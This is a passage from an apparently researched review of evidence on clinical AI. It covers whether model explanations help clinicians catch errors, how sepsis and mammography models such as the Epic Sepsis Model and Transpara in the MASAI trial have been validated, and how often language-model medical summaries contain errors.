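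Spitzer and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, using only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists scored 94% with written reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and written reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. It also has less data, so a real advantage could have gone undetected.

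The most direct evidence is how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses. Those who read GPT-4's written reasoning followed 30% of its wrong diagnoses, about the same as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. If the reasoning had exposed GPT-4's errors, they should have rejected more of the wrong diagnoses. The groups differed mainly in how often they followed right diagnoses. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed right diagnoses 94% of the time even when the reasoning contained errors, and they would presumably have hesitated at some of those errors if they had been using it to check the diagnosis. These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4's written reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis only four times.

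The list of five did more harm than the other two forms. Doctors draw up such lists partly to avoid fixing on one idea too early, yet radiologists who saw GPT-4's list accepted its first entry in most cases where that entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in this study. When a model outperforms its users, text that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy whether or not it improves their judgement. Newer models are more accurate than GPT-4, which should strengthen this effect. The study can't show whether the newer models' reasoning makes their remaining errors easier to catch.

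### Explanations that make a wrong answer convincing

Chanda and colleagues found a similar problem with citations. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported what CORA had said. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one passage supported CORA, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one passage supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

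Physicians had good reason to consider the citations, because CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most raters found at least one passage supportive, compared with 66% when they did not. The danger was in answers that were wrong even though raters found a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues think that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer without containing the evidence for it.

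The figures on resistance come from only 48 decisions, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its sources generously. Their high ratings may be partly a result of changing their minds rather than the cause.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares text and visual explanations, found the same pattern when it scored explanations for correctness. Explanations helped when the AI's answer and the explanation were both right or both wrong. People did worse when a right answer came with a poor explanation. They also did worse when a wrong answer came with a correct explanation, because the explanation persuaded them to accept the answer. For example, a model may accurately describe an opacity on an X-ray but draw the wrong diagnosis from it. A doctor who confirms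 the description may then accept the diagnosis too.

Researchers in Shanghai tested deliberately false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends an insulin dose and lists the factors behind it, using a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with both its dose and the explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14, 1.01 and 0.89 units respectively. The improvement after adding the explanation was not significant, and practice could account for some of it because every clinician went through the steps in the same order.

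Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the explanations for 10 further cases so that factors appeared with the wrong contributions. The explanations then helped less or did harm, most of all for clinicians with one to three years of experience. This shows that the clinicians were reading the explanations and that the junior ones could not reliably recognise incorrect ones. The benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it does not show how many doses got worse.

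He and colleagues asked experts which of the system's normal explanations looked medically wrong, then added rules to the explanation method to prevent them. The system's top ten factors then included 81% of the factors experts had chosen, up from 59%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the network that chose the dose. In one example, the original explanation presented a particular combination of blood glucose and previous insulin as having lowered the recommended dose, when medically it should have raised it. The revised explanation presented it as having raised the dose. If the combination really had lowered the network's recommended dose, the revision would have hidden that fault from the doctor.

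### Boxes and typical examples

The type of explanation can also change how fast clinicians agree with a model. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared local and global explanations of advice on chest X-rays. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious area. The global explanation was a typical image of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it. Radiologists had actually written the advice and prepared both kinds of explanation, without any AI.

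When the advice was right, the 220 physicians reached the correct diagnosis 93% of the time with boxes and 85% with typical images. When it was wrong, they did so 24% of the time with boxes and 26% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. A box is quick to check, but it is also easy to accept without checking. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment does not show that either format is better than none.

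### Why the results differ

The 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review cover different tasks, tools and clinicians, and counting positive and negative results gives a large trial the same weight as a small one. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues is one of the six that found no effect. The studies still suggest several reasons why their results differ.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomised trials and finds that AI support helps with detection but has not been shown to help with open-ended diagnosis. In one colonoscopy trial, software that flags possible polyps during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40% to 55%. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 could have asked it for as much explanation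 as they wanted. Neither trial tested explanations separately, but a likely reason for the difference is that an endoscopist can look at the flagged spot immediately, whereas a paragraph about a rare diagnosis may take an hour to verify.

An explanation therefore helps more if the clinician can check it against the patient. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used three kinds of explanation for an AI that stages cancer. The first let them verify individual lesions on the scan, which helped them catch errors about those lesions but gave them little insight into how the AI had reached the overall stage. The second followed clinical reasoning, and the radiologists trusted it most, though it took more mental effort. They found the third too abstract to be much use, but it lowered their confidence when it revealed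 mistakes in the overall decision.

Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice but are less able to recognise bad advice. In the insulin study, only the junior group became significantly more accurate. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust AI less and, in two studies, were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes helped radiologists only when the AI displayed low confidence, and helped other physicians only when it displayed high confidence. A radiologist can presumably judge for herself whether a doubtful area contains pneumonia, while an emergency physician may have to rely on the AI.

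Time pressure makes checking harder. In one study in the same review, clinicians with a time limit did worse without AI than those with no limit. With AI, they relied on it more and did as well as the others. This reliance helps when the model is right, but a hurried clinician has less time to notice when it is wrong. Explanations also take time to read. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4's written reasoning averaged 189 words per case, three times as long as the plain output. The radiologists in that study had no upper time limit, but a radiologist with 60 scans to report may skip the text and look only at the diagnosis.

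### Remedies that researchers have tested

Evidence is mixed on whether people should decide for themselves before they see a machine's answer, as many guidelines on automation recommend. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research on diagnostic support, in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones hardly did. A doctor who has already made a decision may be reluctant to change it, which protects her from bad advice but also keeps her from using good advice. If the model is usually right, this does more harm than good on average.

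Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't fully protect a clinician from bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians recorded an answer before they saw CORA's, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. They might have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

Kraft and colleagues got a better result by using AI as a second check. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances of sleep, called arousals, on overnight recordings. They worked alone, with a black-box AI, or with a transparent version, and used the AI either from the start or to review their finished work. When they used it for review, the transparent version improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with the black box. However, reviewing took longer, and most specialists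 preferred help from the start.

This result is promising, but the study was very small. The transparent version displayed the AI's confidence and decision threshold as well as the signals that had influenced it, so the explanations may not account for all of the benefit. The researchers also scored the specialists against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours specialists who agree with the AI.

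An interface can also require a deliberate step before the user accepts a suggestion. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often followed AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface included such a step, called "cognitive forcing." Chanda and colleagues propose, but did not test in their study, a medical version that would require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer and would show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject.

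Showing clinicians the model's certainty has had mixed effects. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. Wording also had an effect in another study, where clinicians agreed with AI advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than when it was phrased as a finding. A hospital worried about over-reliance might therefore prefer an alert that reads "high risk of sepsis" to "start antibiotics", though Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the descriptive wording led to better decisions.

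Training clinicians about AI has done little so far to improve their decisions. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's errors. In Jackson and colleagues' review, knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' performance in one study and worsened it in another. General lessons about hallucinations may not help a doctor recognise one wrong sentence in a convincing paragraph.

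Feedback seems more promising, because people usually learn how much to trust a tool by seeing when it fails. Yet none of the 45 studies in the review gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. A doctor who has used the same sepsis score for a year may have learned which alerts to doubt, or may have stopped reading the explanations.

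### Trust, satisfaction and accuracy

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust or like an explanation, and some treat a favourable answer as a success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviews seven studies of medical imaging and finds that explanations were associated with higher trust in four. In one, 70% of the pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. These results don't show that clinicians made fewer mistakes. Higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and a good explanation of a wrong answer should lower trust. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which this happened.

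Clinicians' confidence can rise much more than their accuracy. The clinicians in the insulin study rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 when they worked alone, 7.8 with the AI's dose and 8.5 with the explanation as well. Both groups became more confident, although the senior clinicians' doses hardly improved. A clinician who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate could be less likely to ask a colleague for advice.

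Clinicians' satisfaction with explanations is an equally poor guide to whether they improve decisions. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found all three forms of output about equally helpful, even though one of them, the list, led them to accept most of its wrong diagnoses. In Kraft and colleagues' study, seven of the eight specialists were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes. Most of them preferred to use it from the start, which was faster but less accurate on some measures. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people without expertise trusted a language model's answers more when it added citations, even random ones.

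Clinicians' stated views of AI may also differ from how they use it. Kraft and colleagues describe research in which clinicians expressed doubts about AI advice but relied on it anyway. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes changed how quickly physicians agreed with the advice but had no clear effect on how useful they found it. A hospital that surveys its doctors after a trial of a model that gives explanations will learn whether they want to keep it. To find out whether the explanations protect patients, the hospital would have to include cases that the model gets wrong and count how many of those errors doctors catch with and without the explanations.

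## How can a prediction or image reading be checked from outside?

Doctors act on a troponin result without understanding the chemistry because laboratories have compared the test with the confirmed diagnoses of thousands of patients. Researchers can test a prediction model or an image reader in the same way. They run it on patients whose true condition they know or will learn, and count its errors against that reference standard. The method works for both a points score and a neural network. The result depends heavily on which patients the researchers choose and on how early in the illness they take the model's score.

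### Old records, silent running and trials

Developers usually start by holding back some of their own data and testing the model on it. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, warn that this internal validation almost always overstates how well a model will do in practice. The held-back patients share wards, scanners and coding habits with the rest. External validation tests the model on patients from other places or periods. It showed that the COVID-19 X-ray models relied on shortcuts that worked only within the original image collections. A good result at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at the next, so each hospital also needs a local test.

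In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. The data arrive with their usual gaps and delays, which cleaned archival data can hide. Hiding the output also prevents the model from influencing its own results. A live sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which a common definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, counts as evidence of infection. The alert can therefore make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results for the second Epic model, because they tested it after hospitals had switched it on. However, sepsis rates at their four health systems stayed level, which makes a large effect less likely.

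Neither design shows whether patients benefit. Researchers need a randomised trial to test that, assigning patients by chance to care with or without the model and comparing their outcomes. A highly accurate model can show no benefit in such a trial if its alerts come after doctors have already acted or if staff ignore them.

### What one alert means

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a condition that affects 2% of patients. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and 980 do not.

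| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are true, which gives a positive predictive value of 15.5%. The 98 false alerts come from a small error rate applied to a very large group. If 20% of the patients had the condition, the same model would produce 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts would be true.

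The area under the curve does not show this effect because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, regardless of how many have the condition or where the hospital sets its threshold. In Wong and colleagues' study, the area was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 20% of alerts were true at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of encounters in the analysis, against 6.4% in Oregon).

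Whether 15.5% is good enough depends on what the alert asks for. Abdelqader and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which gives false alerts a price:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × w) / number of patients.

Here w is the harm of one false alert as a fraction of the benefit of one true alert. If the alert leads to a brief bedside check and w is 1/9, the result is (18 − 98/9) / 1,000, equivalent to finding about 7 extra cases per 1,000 patients after subtracting the harm of the false alerts. If the alert leads to a risky drug and w is 1/4, the result is negative, and the hospital would do better with no model.

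Researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. The Epic model scores each patient many times, but most studies reduce each hospital stay to its highest score. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, by stay and by prediction, while the second Epic model ran silently. When counted by stay, the area under the curve was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were true, or about six false alerts for each true one. The prediction-level analysis took the model's highest score over two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeated this for every hour of the stay. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were true.

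The hourly figure is closer to the question a doctor faces when an alert fires, but it depends on the method. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and found areas under the curve between 0.75 and 0.85. Their hospitals had tuned the model to local patients, but the Boston hospitals had not. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate area for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model could not score higher by predicting more risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more common.

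### Calibration and subgroups

A model can rank patients perfectly and still give every one of them the wrong risk. Halving all its predictions would leave the ranking and the area under the curve unchanged, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear to have a 10% risk. To check calibration, researchers group patients with similar predictions and count how many have the event. Among 200 patients with predicted risks near 10%, about 20 should have it. If 40 do, the model underestimates risk in that range, and a doctor who starts treatment at a predicted risk of 15% will miss some patients who should have been treated.

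Dutta and colleagues read the Epic score as a percentage and found that it differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition. That gap was larger than the frequency of sepsis itself, which was between 1.2% and 2.9% of encounters. A hospital can often repair calibration by fitting a curve that converts scores into locally observed risks, but this does not change how the score ranks patients.

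Good overall figures can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results by age, using a threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

Nearly a third of the oldest patients without sepsis triggered an alert. In the youngest group, the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, though that figure is imprecise because only 54 young patients had sepsis. Results differed less between racial groups, with areas under the curve from 0.84 to 0.90.

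The setting matters as much as age. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Most of these patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis, which raised the overall area under the curve to 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition. It was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, and this is the more relevant figure for a ward doctor.

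### The Epic Sepsis Model under test

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. In that test, the area under the curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%).

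The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. If they responded every time the score passed 6, they would have had to assess 109 to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

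Singh gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and his team's. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians recognised sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US public health authorities use, and removed scores that came after the clinician had acted.

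Epic replied that the team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alerts. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the 67% already missed, and the area under the curve of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The company also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. That study compared periods before and after the hospital switched on the alerts, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of anything else that changed.

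The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adults that tested how the model's accuracy depended on the timing of its predictions. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only those from before the first order for a blood culture. The predictions apparently reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis, which showed in the tests and treatments they ordered.

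The first version of the Epic sepsis model did no better in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 encounters and found that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the following six hours. Half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did clearly better at all four health systems, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop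 at their hospitals, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The second version may therefore still get some of its accuracy from clinicians' suspicion.

False alerts are still a problem. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. They suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, but Tuttle and colleagues found that this lowered the area under the curve at their hospitals to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Neither study measured whether the model saves lives.

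### A black box with a trial behind it

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, so no radiologist can follow its calculation. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

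Sánchez reports the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

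Some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years if that was the woman's last scheduled screen. The screen missed some of these cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

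| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. By that standard, AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but the result does not show that it prevented interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, though it did not extend to cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

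This is much stronger evidence than any study of the Epic model provides, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to follow the model's calculation. The first Epic model's calculation was far simpler than Transpara's. Radiologists read every examination in MASAI, so its results don't support using the network alone. The results also come from one national screening programme and don't include deaths from breast cancer. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a test of a similar arrangement in nearly 700,000 women over three years, which should show whether the benefit also occurs in Britain.

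### Drift and new versions

A validated model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, which is called drift. This can happen when a laboratory buys a new analyser, doctors order a test more freely, or the hospital starts to admit sicker patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives rose over time while the share of its alerts that were true fell. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the Epic model's performance every week and detected no drift, but they followed it for less than six months.

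Hospitals struggle to spot drift because outcomes arrive late and in small numbers. In a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month, chance alone moves the monthly sensitivity by about 11 points in either direction, so a bad month could be chance or a real fall from 60% to 50%. The hospital can track other measures daily, such as the number of alerts, the share of missing inputs and the average score. A sudden change in these is a good reason to check whether accuracy has fallen, though it doesn't prove that it has. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding in advance which changes will lead the hospital to restrict or withdraw the model.

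Vendors also change their models deliberately. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved in the US had received software updates. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the top score determines which women get a second reader, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is using an arrangement that the trial did not test, even though the update looks like an improvement.

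### How sure is the model about this patient?

All these measures describe groups. If a model gives a man a 30% risk, that figure doesn't show how much evidence the training data contained about people like him, even if the model is well calibrated. One way to find out is to train the model many times on different random samples of the training data and compare the results. If his predicted risk stays between 27% and 33%, the data support the estimate fairly well. If it ranges from 5% to 60%, the training data probably contained few similar patients. This method can't detect a mistake that all the versions share, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

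Conformal prediction takes another approach. It turns a model's output into a list of possible diagnoses, and the list gets longer when the model is less certain. The method treats the model as a black box and needs only some extra patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training. With 99 such calibration cases and a target of at most 10% errors, it works like this:

1. For each of the 99 patients, take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model did badly on that patient.
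2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
3. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis, and list each one whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The list then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For one breathless patient, the model gives probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for chronic lung disease and 5% for embolism. The list for this patient contains pneumonia and heart failure. If the model gives another patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

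If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for his correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off, which would put that diagnosis on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces long lists. A list of all four diagnoses nearly always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

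The 90% is an average over patients, so the rate can be much lower for some groups. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 straightforward patients and 45% of 100 complicated ones, they contain it for 900 of the 1,000 overall, which meets the target. The rate can also differ from 90% among lists that contain only pneumonia. Developers can set separate cut-offs for groups such as older patients if they have enough calibration cases in each. With only 99 calibration cases in total, the true rate for a particular cut-off might easily be 86% or 94% by chance.

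The guarantee fails when the patients or the scans change. If the hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease arrives, the old cut-off no longer fits, and the lists may be wrong far more often than one time in ten while looking the same as before.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A model trained to choose among four chest diagnoses gives those four probabilities that add up to 100%, whatever image it receives, so it may assign a high probability of pneumonia to an X-ray of a knee. Some systems therefore include a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detection.

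The simplest checks are rules that reject, for example, an age of 340, a missing blood count or an image from a scanner that the developers never tested. For images, developers can also measure how far the features that the network computes for a new scan are from those of the training scans. Or they can train a second network to compress and rebuild normal inputs, then flag any new input that it rebuilds badly.

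Each of these checks needs its own threshold and makes its own errors. A strict threshold will reject many ordinary cases, while a lenient one will let unusual cases through. The checks catch a knee image more easily than a chest X-ray that looks ordinary but shows a disease absent from the training data. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that developers should specify what happens to inputs outside the tested conditions, including when the system should withhold an answer. A clinician who sees "no result, unfamiliar image" at least knows to read the scan without the system's help.

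### When the reference standard is weak

Accuracy figures in a validation study are reliable only if the reference standard is right. When a condition is rare, a few labelling errors can make a good model look poor. For example, a perfect model might be tested on 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill. If the people labelling the records miss 2 of the ill patients and label 10 of the healthy ones (about 1%) as ill, the labels will show 28 ill patients. The model flags only 18 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 64%.

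Labeling errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When researchers test a model against the same radiologists who labeled its training images, the mistakes it learned from them count as correct answers. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin, as are the models trained on those labels. Testing the models against the same labels would understate their errors on darker skin.

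Labels taken from routine records tend to describe what the health system did rather than how ill the patient was. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used future costs to measure patients' need for extra care. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Sepsis-3 has a subtler form of this problem. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a model flags a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats, the study records a false alert.

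Where experts disagree, researchers can ask several to label each case independently, settle the differences by discussion and report how often they disagreed. If two radiologists agree on only 80% of scans, a model's 82% agreement with one of them doesn't show that it is better than the other. What later happens to patients is often a more reliable standard than expert opinion. The MASAI trial followed women after screening and counted the cancers that appeared, information that readers' opinions at the time of screening could not have provided.

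### Questions for a validation study

Abdelqader and colleagues offer clinicians seven questions about AI tools, starting with which decision the tool is supposed to change. For a validation study, the most useful questions are these:

- Who were the patients, and did they include people like mine, in a setting like mine? Look for results by age, sex, race and ward, with the number of cases in each group.
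- Did anyone other than the developer run the test, at a hospital that the developer did not use?
- How did the researchers decide who had the condition, and could the model or the doctors' suspicion have influenced that decision?
- Did they use only predictions made early enough to change treatment?
- At the threshold my hospital uses, how many alerts are false for each true one, and how many cases does the model miss?
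- If the output is a percentage, does it match what happened to patients here?
- How does the model compare with the score we already use, or with clinicians working without it?
- Has a randomised trial shown that patients do better, and did it test this version used in this way?
- What does the software do with missing data or an unfamiliar image?
- Who has checked its performance since installation, and what result would make the hospital switch it off?

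## How can the truth of text written by a language model be checked?

A discharge summary drafted by a language model contains dozens of statements, any of which can be wrong. A sepsis score, by contrast, is a single prediction, and the hospital usually knows within days whether it was right. A doctor can't tell from the language model's average error rate which statements in a summary are wrong, so she has to compare individual statements with a source, such as the patient's record, a guideline or a cited paper. Researchers are trying to automate that comparison.

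### Five kinds of error

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse, but the nursing notes record that they intubated him for a procedure and took the tube out soon afterwards. The summary also mentioned vomiting, which was not in any of the notes the checking program retrieved. The model may have invented it, or the program may have missed the right note.

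Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because there is no wrong sentence to find. One patient in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) was due back the following week to have a small skin cancer removed from his cheek. If a summary left out that appointment, the cancer could go untreated even if every sentence in the summary was true.

The other two kinds mostly affect answers to medical questions. A model may repeat guidance that was correct when its training text was written but has since changed. It may also cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

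Researchers use "hallucination" for several of these errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 publications, only 5 of them empirical studies, and found no agreed definition of the term. Published error rates therefore often measure different things.

### How often models get it wrong

Four studies illustrate the range of text that has been checked. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians at Stanford choose three key facts about each of 30 patients, then checked whether discharge summaries included them. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), ten models summarised abstracts of prostate cancer papers. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*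 (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was given guideline passages to use in its answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered from memory.

| Text | Model | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary, written in one step | GPT-4o | Key fact missing | 52% of key facts |
| Discharge summary, built up note by note | GPT-4o | Key fact missing | 35% of key facts |
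| Discharge summary | Several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Key fact contradicted | 10–25%, depending on the system |
| Summary of a research abstract | Ten, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not supported by the abstract | 9.6% of facts |
| Answer with guideline passages supplied | GPT-4o | Invented | 0–2% of facts |
| Answer with guideline passages supplied | GPT-4o | Inaccurate | 1–5% of facts |
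| Answer from memory | GPT-5.4 | At least one confirmed guideline error in three attempts | 39 of 160 questions |

Even with a low error rate per claim, a document can be likely to contain an error. If 3% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, an answer with 7 claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97⁷), and a summary with 30 claims has a 60% chance.

Human writers also add unsupported statements. Stenzl and colleagues report that 40.6% of the facts in lay summaries written by people had no support in the abstract. This figure is a poor comparison with text written by a model, because the lay summaries covered different papers and the study would have counted an explanation of a technical term, or a result taken from the body of the paper, as a hallucination. Several of the study's authors work for Pfizer.

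None of these figures covers the visit notes that ambient scribes draft. Those notes are based on a conversation, so a checker would need the recording or a reliable transcript.

### Checking one claim at a time

Most automated checkers follow the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. "He was extubated and moved to the ward" becomes two claims.
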